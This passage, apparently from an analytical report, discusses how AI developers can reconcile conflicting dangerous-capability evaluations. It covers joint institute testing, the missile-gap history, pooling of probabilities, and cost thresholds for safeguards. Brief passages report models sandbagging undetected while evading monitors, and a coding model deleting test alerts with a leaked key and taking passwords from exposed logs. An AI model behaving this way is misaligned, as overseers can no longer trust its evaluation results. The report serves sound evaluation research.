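Government AI institutes have begun to run comparisons of this kind. Their network dates from 2024 and, according to UK AISI (2026), has members in nine countries and the European Union. Singapore AISI's *A Pilot Testing Exercise from the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* (2024) describes a trial on one model that the American, British and Singaporean institutes led. The Australian Department of Industry's *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025) describes a second exercise, which looked at how well models follow safety rules in different languages.

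In the third exercise, the institutes cared less about the scores than about what affects them, according to Seah, Zheng and colleagues (2026) in *International Joint Testing Exercise*. For the cybersecurity part, the UK institute, Australia and the EU's AI Office tested two openly released models, labelled E and F in the report, on hacking puzzles from two benchmarks, Cybench (40 professional-level tasks) and Intercode (79 tasks). All three started from the same baseline of ten attempts per task, 2.5 million tokens per attempt, and access to a command line and Python. They then changed one setting at a time and held the others constant.

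Most of the settings barely mattered. Rewording the prompt had no significant effect. Neither did removing a tool, because the models worked around it, for example by running Python from the command line. Doubling the token budget produced almost no extra successes, even though model E ran out of tokens in about 81% of its failed attempts at Cybench. It tended to use them up repeating steps without making progress. The choice of benchmark mattered far more. In one set of runs, model E succeeded in about 67% of its attempts at Intercode and about 10% at Cybench. If two institutes had each tested "hacking ability" on a different one of these benchmarks, their results would have differed widely, and adjusting the settings would not have explained the difference.

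These results may not apply to frontier models. Seah and colleagues warn that a low token limit could hide the abilities of more capable models. The UK institute's later tests on simulated networks support this warning, since performance was still rising at 100 million tokens.

Temperature, which controls how randomly a model chooses words, was the only setting with a clear effect. As the institutes raised it from 0.55 to 1.15, model E's average score on Intercode fell by about 39%, while model F's changed little. The institutes suspect that this difference came from the models' different settings for excluding unlikely words, rather than from the models themselves. Although the institutes' purpose was to compare methods, their report's list of key findings contradicts its results by naming F as the sensitive model.

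By reading transcripts, the institutes found faults that the scores would have hidden. A keyword search found signs of trouble with the test environment in 40% of model F's failed attempts and 13% of model E's. Both models failed one task all ten times, and in at least one attempt the test machine couldn't reach an online file that opened normally in a web browser. The instructions for another task misnamed a file, which caused four of ten attempts to fail. Model F also solved 45 of the 79 Intercode tasks in some attempts but not in others. If two teams had each tried such a task once, a difference between their results would have meant very little.

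Another part of the exercise tested whether AI agents would commit fraud or leak private information, in nine languages. The institutes had trouble agreeing on what counted as a pass. Human scorers and the AI models acting as judges disagreed on 15% to 41% of tasks, depending on the judge and the language. When an agent began a harmful task and then stopped to ask a question, the humans failed it for partly complying, while some AI judges passed it. The human scorers also sometimes disagreed with one another. Seah and colleagues recommend that teams settle the pass and fail criteria for ambiguous tasks before testing.

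Unlike a metrological comparison, the exercise compared settings rather than institutes, so its results don't show how much the institutes would have differed if each had followed the same instructions independently. An estimate of that difference would be useful before a dispute. Members have continued to work on common methods, and the US standards agency, NIST (2026), reports a preliminary consensus on automated evaluations from a meeting in San Diego in December 2025.

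### Adversarial collaboration

The institutes were colleagues, but a developer and an outside evaluator may distrust each other, and each may expect the other to choose whichever test suits its own side. Psychologists have a method for such disputes called adversarial collaboration, in which opponents design a test together and state their predictions beforehand, usually with a neutral mediator.

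Daniel Kahneman, who promoted the method, used it on a dispute about money and happiness. In 2010 he and Angus Deaton reported that Americans' day-to-day happiness stopped rising above a household income of about $75,000 a year. In 2021 Matthew Killingsworth, who had used a smartphone app to ask people how they felt at random moments, reported that happiness kept rising well beyond that point. Kahneman and Killingsworth then worked together, with the psychologist Barbara Mellers as the neutral party. They agreed on a hypothesis that could explain both results, that happiness stops rising with income only for an unhappy minority, and tested it on Killingsworth's data from 33,391 working adults.

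The hypothesis held up. In 2023 they reported that among the least happy 15% to 20% of people, happiness rose with income up to about $100,000 and then levelled off, while for most others it kept rising. The 2010 survey didn't detect the continued rise because nearly all reasonably happy people gave the same answers to its yes-or-no questions. Kahneman had found a real plateau, but he misread it as a plateau in happiness when his questions could only detect changes in misery.

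Such projects don't always end in agreement. Supporters of two rival theories of consciousness agreed in advance on what each theory predicted for a large set of brain-imaging experiments. The results, published in 2025, contradicted important predictions of both theories, and neither camp gave up its theory. Writing down the predictions was still useful because outsiders could see where each theory had failed.

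### The missile gap

The American dispute over Soviet missiles between 1957 and 1961 was a much larger test of reconciling estimates. In August 1957 the Soviet Union announced a successful test of an intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM), and US agencies began to argue about how many it would deploy. Many politicians feared a "missile gap" in the Soviets' favour. The forecasts appeared in National Intelligence Estimates, which are formal judgements issued for the whole US intelligence community and may include dissents from individual agencies.

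Parkinson and Potter, in *Closing the Missile Gap*, a declassified CIA history, set these forecasts beside the number of launchers that later analysis established. In mid-1963 the Soviets had 91. The successive forecasts for that date were:

| Date of estimate | Main estimate | Air Force | Army and Navy |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 1960 | 350–450 | 640 | no separate figure |
| August 1960 | 400 (CIA director's choice) | 700 | 200 |
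| June 1961 | 150–300 | 550 | 100–200 |
| September 1961 | 75–125 | 250 | no separate figure |

Early on, a failed prediction had changed people's minds. In November 1958 a panel of missile experts expected the Soviets to carry out 20 to 30 more ICBM tests by the following July. When the panel met again in August 1959, there had been only 15. It concluded that the Soviet programme was moving at a deliberate pace and was not the crash effort the agencies had believed it to be, and even the Air Force agreed.

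The Air Force disagreed with the other agencies about what the evidence meant. According to the February 1960 estimate, the Soviets probably wanted enough missiles for deterrence and a pre-emptive attack. The Air Force thought they wanted decisive military superiority and would build enough missiles to achieve it. After a hostile Senate hearing, Allen Dulles, the CIA director, ordered the agencies to sort out their differences. Two working groups reviewed the evidence on every suspected factory and launch site, and every member had to disclose the evidence his own agency had. The Air Force had kept a long list of suspected sites largely to itself and handed it over only after a formal request.

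By April the group on launch sites had examined about 95 locations. It could confirm only one, the known test range at Tyuratam. It rated four others as possible and none as probable. Yet the agencies disagreed more after sharing their evidence. Their next estimate, in August, covered a wider range than the last and carried 36 dissenting footnotes.

They disagreed about what it meant to have found nothing. CIA analysts estimated that a force of 500 missiles would need up to 500,000 construction workers and many factories, and nobody had seen signs of work on that scale. The Air Force replied that US intelligence was missing the signs. The U-2 spy plane had photographed only part of the Soviet Union, so nobody could prove the Air Force wrong. According to the US State Department's text of the August estimate, *Soviet Capabilities for Long Range Attack Through Mid–1965*, there was too little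 direct evidence to establish the scale of the programme, so the estimate relied partly on arguments about Soviet strategy. The Army objected in a footnote that much of the direct evidence was negative, and that dismissing it as insufficient led to unrealistically high forecasts.

The first usable satellite photographs arrived that same month, and a December mission photographed an ICBM site for the first time. An explosion at the test range in October 1960 eventually led analysts to a second type of ICBM, and Oleg Penkovsky, a Soviet colonel spying for the CIA and the British, called the missile gap a hoax. In the summer of 1961 better photographs identified two launch complexes. That September, the US State Department's *Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces* (1961) put the current force at 10 to 25 launchers, down from 50 to 100 in the main estimate three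 months earlier. Day's *Of myths and missiles* dates the definitive proof to a satellite mission late in 1961.

The September estimate also explained the error. The first Soviet ICBM was powerful and reliable but too cumbersome to deploy in large numbers. The agencies now believed that Soviet leaders had decided around 1958 to build only a few and wait for its successor. The continued tests had misled nearly everyone because they looked like preparation for wide deployment.

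Argument alone brought some of the agencies close to the truth, but it did not settle the dispute. In June 1961 the Army and Navy estimated that the Soviets had "a few" launchers, and the real number was four, but they had no way to convince the Air Force. The photographs gave them stronger evidence, partly because analysts now knew how much they had searched. They estimated that they had good coverage of more than half the areas where ICBMs were most likely to be, so finding few sites there was evidence that few existed. Even so, the Air Force continued to dissent, putting the existing Soviet force at about 50. A developer that hopes to rule out a dangerous ability likewise needs to know how much its tests have covered.

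The missile gap also shows a weakness in the argument that a conflict means at least one side is wrong, because every side may be wrong. In August 1960 all the agencies' forecasts for 1963 were wrong, and even the lowest was more than twice the true figure of 91. Explaining why the Air Force forecast 700 missiles and the Army 200 would not have led anyone to the true figure. Two AI evaluators who trace their disagreement to a harness may likewise share a mistake about the tasks, and agreeing may make them more confident in it.

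### Time, ceilings and the developer's control

The missile dispute lasted four years, but a developer usually has only weeks. Even the AI institutes, which had no release to delay, had time for only two changes to the prompt and two to the tools. A deadline limits the delay, but if the conflict is still unexplained when it passes, the developer needs another way to decide. Explaining the conflict first is most attractive when the likely causes are easy to check, or when the developer can meanwhile restrict the model to vetted customers. How long it should wait beyond that depends on the possible harm and on the chance that another test would change the decision.

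The search can also do damage. On 1 May 1960, the Soviets shot down a U-2 that was on its way to photograph suspected missile sites. Its loss ended U-2 flights over the Soviet Union when the agencies most needed photographs.

Tests that have reached their ceiling cause a different problem. With OpenAI's features in the harness, GPT-6 Astra scored so close to 100% on ARC-AGI-3 that extra reasoning effort had almost no room to make a difference. An investigator changing one factor at a time would learn almost nothing from such a test, much as the 2010 happiness survey could not distinguish contented people from delighted ones. Even knowing why estimates differ doesn't always show which one is right. METR knew why its three time horizons for GPT-5.6 Sol differed, but it couldn't trust any of them. Harder tasks would help, but timing three skilled people on each of 20 forty-hour tasks takes 2,400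 hours, more than a year's work for one person.

The developer's control over the inquiry is harder to fix. The developer supplies the model, decides who sees the transcripts and usually chooses the release date. It can declare the difference explained after a quick look if it wants to release, or keep asking for one more test if an outside result is embarrassing, while it goes on using the model internally. In the missile dispute, Dulles and the board that oversaw the agencies could require the Air Force to produce its list, but a hired evaluator has no such power over a developer.

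The two sides could agree at the start that if either withholds transcripts or settings past the deadline, the decision will be based on the other side's estimate. This would remove most of the benefit of stalling, but the developer could still break the agreement unless someone outside the company can enforce it.

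## The case for combining the estimates and weighing the costs

A developer whose deadline has passed still has to decide what to do with its model, even if nobody has explained why the evaluators disagree. It can combine the conflicting estimates into a single probability that the model has crossed the capability threshold. It can then compare how bad each of two mistakes would be: adding safeguards the model doesn't need, or releasing a dangerous model without them.

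Combining estimates and weighing costs are both much older than frontier AI. Statisticians have studied formulas for pooling estimates since at least the 1960s, and comparing costs is a standard way to decide whether to act on a weather forecast. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, applies the cost comparison to AI evaluations, and researchers who model AI risk use pooling to combine experts' judgements. Using both to settle a dispute before a release is mostly an inference from their work.

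People who favour this approach would pool probabilities, not test scores. An executive in the invented case might think the notes file and leaked passwords are equally likely to explain the six successes. If she takes the first explanation to mean that the model has crossed the threshold and the second to mean that it hasn't, she can reasonably put the probability that it has at 50%.

### From test results to probabilities

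Suppose a developer, a government institute and a hired outside group have all tested a model. Before testing, each thought there was a 30% chance that it had crossed the cyberattack threshold. Now the developer says 5%, the institute 20% and the outside group 60%.

The arithmetic behind such figures is easiest in odds, meaning the probability that something is true divided by the probability that it is false. A 30% probability is odds of 0.3/0.7, or about 0.43. A test result multiplies these odds by its likelihood ratio, which is the probability of getting that result if the model has crossed the threshold, divided by the probability of getting it if the model hasn't. The three evaluators might have reasoned like this:

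| Evaluator | Result | Chance of a successful break-in if the model has crossed the threshold | Chance if it hasn't | Likelihood ratio | New probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | No break-in | 90% | 10% | 0.1/0.9 = 0.11 | about 5% |
| Institute | No break-in | 50% | 10% | 0.5/0.9 = 0.56 | about 20% |
| Outside group | Break-in | 70% | 20% | 0.7/0.2 = 3.5 | 60% |

The developer and the institute saw the same result, and their estimates differ by a factor of four only because the developer trusts its tests more. Kaur wants evaluators to measure how often a test detects the ability by running the test on a reference model known to have it. Developers routinely build such models, but according to Kaur almost none publish the detection rate. The false-alarm rate matters just as much. If a test gives a positive result for 90% of dangerous models and 85% of safe ones, a negative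 result cuts the odds of danger by only a third.

### Two pooling formulas

Linear pooling is ordinary averaging. For the three evaluators it gives (5% + 20% + 60%)/3, or about 28%.

The main alternative is to average the log-odds, ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)), and convert the result back into a probability. The three log-odds are −2.94, −1.39 and 0.41, and their average is −1.31, or a probability of about 21%. *From Proper Scoring Rules to Max-Min Optimal Forecast Aggregation* (2021) calls the two methods by far the most studied, and introduces them with the example of a meteorologist whose hurricane models give probabilities of 10%, 25% and 70%.

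The right formula depends on how the estimates are related. *Every pooling rule has its world* (Tammet, Järv and Draheim, 2026) shows this by constructing a situation to fit each rule. Linear pooling is exactly right when each estimate describes a different possible case and only one case is real. For example, the executives might believe that attackers will use a harness like one of the three evaluators', but have no idea which. If each evaluator's figure is correct for its own harness, linear pooling gives the right answer, 28%.

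Averaging log-odds is right in stranger circumstances, such as when two evaluators start from even odds, have independent evidence, and each report log-odds twice as large as their evidence justifies. The correct answer is then half of one figure plus half of the other, which is their average.

If the evaluators have independent evidence and don't exaggerate, neither average is right. The developer should multiply the odds they all started from by all three likelihood ratios. Using the ratios implied by the rounded estimates, the result is about 10%. This result depends heavily on the starting point. If all three had started at 10% instead of 30% and reported the same final figures, the combined probability would be 62%, higher than any of the three estimates, because two of the evaluators would have raised their estimate instead of lowering it. Evaluators should therefore report their starting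 estimates as well as their final ones.

*Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) reports that averaging log-odds typically beats linear pooling on real data, perhaps because it gives more influence to experts who are confident that something won't happen. That is awkward in a dispute about danger, because a developer that wants to release its model could greatly lower the combined estimate by claiming to be very sure. If the developer changed its estimate from 5% to 0.1%, the linear pool would barely move, from 28% to 27%, while the log-odds pool would fall from 21% to 7%.

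### Comparing the two errors

Let *C* be the cost of adding safeguards that turn out to be needless, including engineering time, lost sales and customers whose legitimate requests the filters block. Let *L* be the extra loss if the model really has the capability and the developer releases it without safeguards. If the probability of the capability is *p*, adding safeguards has an expected error cost of (1 − *p*)*C*, and leaving them out has an expected error cost of *pL*. Adding them is cheaper when (1 − *p*)*C* < *pL*, which rearranges to

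*p* > *C*/(*C* + *L*).

Kaur states the same rule in terms of odds, allowing deployment only if the odds that the model is unsafe are no higher than *C*/*L*. Tammet and colleagues apply the *C*/*L* threshold to the probability instead, because they count the cost of a precaution whether or not it proves necessary, and count the whole loss from an error. The two versions agree when applied to the same costs. Suppose safeguards cost *C* in either case and an unguarded release of a dangerous model costs 4*C* in total. Missing the danger then costs 3*C* more than catching it, so Kaur's threshold is odds of *C*/3*C*, or 1 to 3, and Tammet's is a probability of *C*/4*C*. Both are equivalent to a 25% probability that the model is unsafe.

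With *L* = 3*C*, the developer should add safeguards if the estimate is above 25%. The linear pool is 28% and the log-odds pool is 21%, so the two formulas lead to opposite decisions. With *L* = 50*C*, the threshold drops to about 2%, and the developer should add safeguards even at its own estimate of 5%.

| Estimate | Probability | Safeguards worthwhile if *L* is more than | Decision at *L* = 3*C* | Decision at *L* = 50*C* |
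|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | 5% | 19*C* | No safeguards | Safeguards |
| Institute | 20% | 4*C* | No safeguards | Safeguards |
| Log-odds pool | 21% | 3.7*C* | No safeguards | Safeguards |
| Linear pool | 28% | 2.5*C* | Safeguards | Safeguards |
| Outside group | 60% | 0.7*C* | Safeguards | Safeguards |

The choice between the two averages therefore matters only when *L* is between about 2.5 and 3.7 times *C*. Even at *L* = 3*C*, the wrong choice adds little to the developer's expected cost. If the true probability is 28% and the developer leaves the safeguards out, that cost rises by about 0.13*C*. For catastrophic harms *L* is probably far above this range, so executives would do better to argue about *L* than about which average to use.

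Simulations by Tammet and colleagues show a similar pattern. When two sources had independent evidence, averaging their probabilities instead of multiplying their odds raised the avoidable cost by about 10% with the bar at 20%, but had no effect with the bar at 50%. For two estimates, averaging probabilities, averaging log-odds and multiplying odds from an even start always give answers on the same side of 50%, so an experiment that checks only which answer is more likely would find no difference between them. But a rule for dangerous capabilities normally has a bar well below 50%, where the formulas can lead to different decisions.

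There is no established figure for *L*. It includes harm to people who never dealt with the company, while the developer bears most of *C* itself, so the developer has a reason to choose a low figure for *L*. People without a commercial interest will disagree about *L* too. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) makes a similar point about when a system should trigger an audit, noting that stakeholders differ in whether they more readily accept needless audits or dangerous systems that escape scrutiny.

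The rule also works with more than two options. Suppose the developer could first release the model only to vetted security firms, with an expected error cost of 0.2*C* if the danger is imaginary and 0.5*C* if it is real. At *L* = 3*C*, this option would cost less than 0.3*C* under either pool, while the better of the other two would cost at least 0.64*C*, so the executives wouldn't need to choose a formula.

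*The Oracle's Gambit* (Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) analyses this sort of staged release as a game between an AI developer, network defenders and an attacker. The developer decides how long defenders have the model before everyone else, weighing their head start against the drawbacks of delaying the public release. In the game, early access for defenders alone helps them, but giving the model to both sides at once doesn't, and can leave defenders worse off because patching a flaw takes longer than exploiting it. The result depends on abilities that the researchers estimated with a panel of language models, but defenders have also benefited from early access in practice. Mozilla used Claude Mythos Preview to find and fix 271 flaws in Firefox before the model's public release.

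### What another test is worth

The developer can use the same arithmetic to decide how long to wait for more evidence. With the linear pool of 28% and *L* = 3*C*, a developer that runs no further test adds safeguards. These have a 72% chance of being needless, so the expected error cost is 0.72*C*. A perfect test would remove that cost, so the developer shouldn't accept a delay that costs more than 0.72*C*. If needless safeguards would cost $10 million and each week of delay costs $1 million, the longest worthwhile delay is about seven weeks, or less once the cost of the test is included.

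Someone who preferred the log-odds pool would leave out the safeguards. The expected error cost of that decision is 21% of 3*C*, or 0.64*C*, so they would accept almost as long a delay. The two sides disagree about whether to include the safeguards today, but they could easily agree to spend six weeks on a decisive test.

Suppose the next test is imperfect, detecting the ability in 90% of models that have it and giving a false alarm for 10% of those that don't. A negative result would cut the probability that the model has the ability from 28% to about 4%. At *L* = 3*C*, the developer could then drop the safeguards, and the test is worth about 0.56*C*.

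At *L* = 50*C* the same test is worth nothing, because the developer would add the safeguards whatever the result. Even after a negative result, the probability would be 4%, double the 2% threshold. To justify leaving the safeguards out, the evidence would have to cut the odds about twentyfold, and a negative result on this test cuts them only ninefold. Two negative results from independent tests of this quality would be enough.

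Kaur shows how demanding such standards can become when harmful responses are rare. Suppose missing a danger is 100 times as bad as delaying release unnecessarily, and the evaluator initially considers two possible harm rates, one twice the other, equally likely. If the higher rate is 1%, 915 independent prompts with no harmful responses are enough to justify release. If it is 0.01%, the evaluator needs more than 92,000 such prompts.

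When the potential losses are this unequal, more testing can only show that the safeguards are unnecessary. If the developer trusts the safeguards, it can therefore release the model with them and continue testing. The burden of running the safeguards while it tests may be much smaller than that of holding back the release.

Judging each further test separately can be a mistake. *Optimal Stopping in Sequential Clinical Prediction* (2026) gives an example in which doctors can obtain pathology information in stages. Measured on the same scale, the first extra stage cost 0.01 and reduced the expected loss from wrong decisions by 0.012, a net gain of only 0.002. The next stage cost another 0.02 and reduced the loss by 0.056. The costs were only illustrative, but AI evaluators could face the same pattern if a notes file helps only a model that also has a large token budget.

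*Knowing When to Stop* (2026) points out that slow evaluations also leave developers less time to fix problems, and that a single task in some benchmarks can use hundreds of dollars' worth of tokens. It recommends stopping a test once its result is precise enough and moving the effort to cases that are still uncertain, particularly those near the limit of a model's abilities.

### Evaluators who share their methods

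Three estimates can contain much less information than they seem to if the evaluators all used the same public benchmark, whose answers had leaked, or all relied on the developer's advice about the harness.

If each estimate has an error with variance *σ*², and any two errors have a correlation of *ρ*, the average of *n* estimates has an error variance of *σ*²[1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*]/*n*. That average is as precise as the average of *n*/[1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*] independent estimates. With three estimates and a correlation of 0.8, that is 3/2.6, or about 1.15. Adding more evaluators of the same kind hardly helps, since even an unlimited number would be only as precise as 1.25 independent ones. Kaur uses the same formula for test prompts written from a common template, and warns that it is an approximation when the outcomes are yes or no.

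Correlation also makes the spread of the estimates a poor guide to how wrong the pooled estimate could be. The spread reflects only the errors that evaluators don't share, which account for a fifth of the error variance when the correlation is 0.8, so executives who rely on it will be far too confident.

Accounting for correlated errors can change the decision. Suppose the developer and the institute used nearly the same tests, with errors correlated at 0.8 on the log-odds scale, while the outside group built its own. The first two estimates together carry as much information as 1.11 independent ones, so the outside group should get 47% of the weight instead of a third. The log-odds pool then rises from 21% to 28%, above the threshold at *L* = 3*C*. A fourth evaluator with new methods would add roughly as much information as the developer and the institute do together.

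Forecasters sometimes push the pooled figure further from 50%, which is the opposite of discounting for overlap. They reason that several people with different information should be more confident together than separately. Tammet and colleagues cite studies in which this improved scores in forecasting tournaments. In the worked example, multiplying the pooled log-odds by 1.5 would lower the probability from 21% to 12%. That is hard to justify if the low estimates come from the same tests. When Tammet and colleagues simulated two sources that shared half their evidence, the correct adjustment depended on what the shared evidence was in each case, so no single multiplier gave the right answer.

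### Weighting evaluators by their record

Equal weights are also hard to defend if some evaluators are better judges than others. Roger Cooke, a mathematician at Delft University of Technology, developed a method for testing this. Experts answer the questions of interest along with calibration questions from their own field, whose answers the organisers know or will soon learn. For each quantity, an expert gives a median and a range that should contain the true value 90% of the time.

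Hanea and Nane explain in *An in-depth perspective on the Classical Model* that an expert's weight is the product of two scores. The calibration score measures how well the expert's ranges fit the true answers. An expert whose 90% ranges contain the truth for only four questions out of ten scores very badly, since a well-calibrated expert would do that poorly about once in 7,000 tries. The information score rewards narrow ranges, because anyone can be well calibrated by giving very wide ones.

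The best evidence comes from *Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting* (Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi, 2020), which covers 49 studies with 530 experts and 580 calibration questions. About three-quarters of the experts failed a standard test of calibration at the 5% level. To see whether weighting the experts helped, the researchers calculated weights from 80% of the questions in each study and tested them on the rest. The weighted pool beat the equally weighted one in 42 of the 49 studies. The weighted pool's ranges were slightly less well calibrated but considerably narrower.

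They also checked whether the best experts had merely been lucky, by randomly shuffling answers among the members of each panel a thousand times. The real panel's average calibration beat 95% of the shuffled panels in 20 of the 49 studies, when only two or three would be expected if luck explained the differences between experts.

Cooke is assessing his own method, and he and his colleagues acknowledge limits in the data. In an ice-sheet study with 20 experts and 16 calibration questions, changing the questions used to set the weights made several experts' weights jump between zero and one. The results support the method in general more than any particular set of weights.

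A lesson from the same data that is easier to apply is to ask evaluators for whole ranges and pool them properly. In one study, 48 experts estimated how many of 11,277 samples of raw ground beef had tested positive for salmonella. The true number was 200. The average of their medians was 533, while the median of their pooled distributions was close to 200, even with equal weights. Averaging the ends of the ranges is worse. If one evaluator's 90% range for a model's time horizon is 5 to 10 hours and another's is 60 to 100, the averaged range is 32.5 to 55 hours, and both evaluators would reject nearly all of it. A proper pool gives weight to both ranges and little to the gap between them.

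AI evaluators could build calibration records fairly easily by having each team predict how a dozen older models will do on a new harness or benchmark before it comes into use. The records would show which teams are good at predicting test results, though that is only part of judging whether a model could break into a real company. At *L* = 3*C*, the choice of weights could easily change the decision. Giving the outside group 60% of the weight, the institute 30% and the developer 10% raises the linear pool to 42.5%, while swapping the outside group's and developer's weights lowers it to 15%.

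Cooke's method has at least been applied to panels of AI models. *Uncertainty-Aware Trust Estimation for Multi-LLM Systems via Structured Expert Judgement* (2026) used it to weight language models' answers to questions and found that it gave the best overall balance of accuracy, calibration and robustness, though it did not score best on every measure.

### Expert panels on AI risk

Since 2025 several groups have used structured expert judgement to assess AI risks, mostly to estimate how much harm would follow from a given level of ability. In *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) asked nine cybersecurity experts what a model's scores on two hacking benchmarks implied for one kind of attack. The experts estimated quantities such as the number of attackers, the number of attempts and the chance of success, then discussed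 their main disagreements and estimated again. The researchers combined the experts' results into a mixture distribution, which is linear pooling applied to whole ranges of outcomes.

The experts differed widely in confidence. They disagreed more about quantities, such as the number of attackers, than about probabilities, and they disagreed more when the model could solve harder tasks. This is discouraging for pooling estimates about a frontier model, where the hardest tasks matter most. The researchers advise against using their exact numbers for decisions yet.

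They also tried using language models as experts. The models' probabilities were close to the humans', but their estimates of total risk were lower and less uncertain, particularly at high levels of AI ability. Simulated experts based on one model would presumably also share most of its errors.

A companion paper, *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025), describes how its experts give estimates using the IDEA protocol ("investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate"). Each expert first gives the lowest and highest plausible values, then a best guess, and finally how likely the range is to contain the true value. This order is meant to reduce overconfidence.

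Other panels have asked much broader questions. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) surveyed 272 experts using the Delphi method, in which participants revise their answers after seeing a summary of everyone else's. The experts estimated that, if current trends continue, 18 of 24 kinds of AI risk each have at least a 10% chance of causing catastrophic harm within five years, defined as more than a million deaths or losses above $100 billion. These estimates might help to set *L*, but they provide little evidence about whether a particular model has crossed a threshold.

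Expert panels matter most for biological weapons, where there is little else to use. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) notes that cybersecurity experts can compare their estimates with decades of recorded attacks, while biosecurity experts mostly reason about attacks that have never happened. It recommends training them in calibration and drawing out their disagreements carefully. The scarcity of past biological attacks also makes it hard to write good calibration questions for Cooke's method.

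### Mismatched, biased and invented numbers

A combined estimate is meaningless if the individual estimates measure different things. For example, averaging the three time horizons that METR calculated for GPT-5.6 Sol gives at least 117 hours, a figure that corresponds to none of METR's scoring rules. The evaluators must therefore agree on a question before anyone pools their answers, which requires only the first step of the procedure for explaining a difference. Once they have agreed to estimate, say, the chance that a criminal gang with $100,000 could use the model to break into a well-defended network, each evaluator can adjust its estimate for the weaknesses of its own tests.

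Shared bias is harder to deal with. A weighted average always lies between the lowest estimate and the highest, so no weighting of the US agencies' missile forecasts of August 1960 could have been right, because even the lowest was far too high. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) warns that experts may give too much weight to a recent, well-publicised failure. A panel that met just after a famous AI-assisted attack would probably overestimate the danger of the next model, and Cooke's method would detect this only if the calibration questions provoked the same bias.

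Critics can also object that the probabilities are invented. An evaluator who says 20% may have no better reason for it than for 10% or 35%, and a formula that turns such guesses into 28.3% makes them look like measurements. According to Cooke and colleagues, the US Defense Intelligence Agency adopted experts' probabilities in 1976 and dropped them a few years later because nobody had validated them. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026), which drew on a workshop of 22 experts, lists getting well-calibrated figures from experts among the field's unsolved problems. It also reports no consensus on what state-of-the-art risk modelling is, although the code of practice under the EU's AI Act tells developers to use it.

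Murray and colleagues reply that publishing numbers lets experts see exactly where they disagree, which is much harder when everyone says "moderate risk". That is a good reason to write the numbers down but a weaker reason to act on them. But a developer that acts without them still implicitly judges probabilities and harms. If it leaves out safeguards when a missed danger would do 50 times as much harm as a needless precaution, it is acting as if the probability of danger were below 2%.

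The developer can also avoid relying on precise figures by working backwards from the decision. The executives don't need to know whether the probability is 21% or 28% if they can agree that a missed danger would be at least 20 times as bad as needless safeguards. Safeguards are then justified at any probability of 5% or more, and even the most optimistic of the three evaluators gives a higher figure. If the executives think the ratio is nearer three, the decision depends on guesses, and a decisive test would be worth several weeks' delay. This method only works if the evaluators reached their figures separately, because negotiated figures may reflect little more than who bargained harder.

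## The case for acting on the highest credible estimate

Instead of pooling the estimates, a developer can also act on the highest one that stands up to checking. In the invented case, it would plan for a model that breaks into six networks out of ten, unless someone could show that the six successes weren't real. The executives would only have to choose safeguards as if that figure were true, even if they didn't believe it.

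This view is mostly an inference from what Anthropic and OpenAI did in 2025 and 2026, when both companies strengthened safeguards because they could not rule out a dangerous capability. Developers needed such a rule less before then. Lawrence Chan of METR explains in Transformer's *The way we evaluate AI model safety might be about to break* that companies implicitly relied on low test scores, since a model that failed a biology quiz could hardly help anyone build a weapon. Once models matched experts on the quizzes, companies could no longer rely on that argument.

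The case for the rule has three premises:

1. Tests miss real abilities more often than they show abilities that aren't there.
2. After release, users will find better ways of using the model than the evaluators did.
3. The harm may be irreversible, while a developer can usually remove a safeguard it turns out not to need.

If all this is true, the lower estimates are probably too low, and mistakenly trusting them is harder to undo than mistakenly trusting a higher one. The developer should then choose its safeguards based on the highest estimate that remains credible after scrutiny.

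### Missed abilities and false successes

A genuine success shows that a model can do a task, but a model that fails one attempt may still be capable of it. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (Zhang, 2026) quotes the machine-learning professor David Krueger, who told Canada's House of Commons that current tests can show that a system is dangerous but "cannot show that it is safe". A model may also hide what it can do. When OpenAI pushed GPT-6 Astra to evade its monitors, the model could deliberately underperform on tests without being detected.

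But tests do sometimes show abilities that aren't there. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) describes two cases involving a coding model released that February. In one practice network, the model had to reach its target without setting off too many alarms. It set them off, then found a key that the test's own logging service had exposed, and used it to delete the alerts. After OpenAI fixed the fault, the model kept trying similar tricks and failed. In another network, it took a password from exposed logs instead of finding the weakness that the designers had planted. When OpenAI fixed that fault, the model found the planted weakness too. Both original successes would have looked equally good in a table of scores, but only one of them held up. (A real attacker would use an exposed key as well, so even the other run is evidence of something.)

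Evaluators can also build caution into the scoring. When OpenAI judges whether a model has crossed a threshold, it counts refusals as successes so that they don't lead it to underestimate the model's abilities. This is sensible for a single test, but if a developer also takes the highest of several estimates and treats "cannot rule out" as equivalent to "has crossed", it has added three safety margins and may not know their combined size.

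Choosing the highest estimate adds an upward bias. Suppose several evaluators' estimates are right on average, with independent, normally distributed errors of standard deviation *σ*. The highest of three will be too high by about 0.85*σ* on average, and the highest of ten by about 1.54*σ*. If tests instead typically understate ability by 0.85*σ*, taking the highest of three corrects the bias almost exactly, but taking the highest of ten overshoots. So even if tests usually err low, that doesn't justify acting on the highest estimate regardless of how many there are.

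### After release

A released model has far more users than any evaluator has staff, and those users have months to experiment. In a post for METR (2026), a researcher who helped run a large trial of AI-assisted novices points out that outsiders may need months to develop the tools and techniques that make a model more useful. OpenAI nearly tripled GPT-5.6 Sol's score on ARC-AGI-3 by changing only two settings, so users seem likely to find improvements that evaluators missed.

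Evaluators have some advantages over attackers, though. They can often test a model without its safeguards, and they may be more patient. The security company Irregular says in its *Model Evaluation* that it let GPT-5.3-Codex make up to 1,000 tool calls in each run. When the model gave up or asked for hints, Irregular told it to carry on, whereas many criminals would have stopped sooner.

Whether a developer can undo a release depends on how it releases the model. If it publishes the weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, anyone can copy them, remove the safeguards and pass them on. Zhang therefore treats such releases as irreversible. A developer that runs the model on its own computers can tighten the filters or withdraw access, although it can't undo an attack that has already happened.

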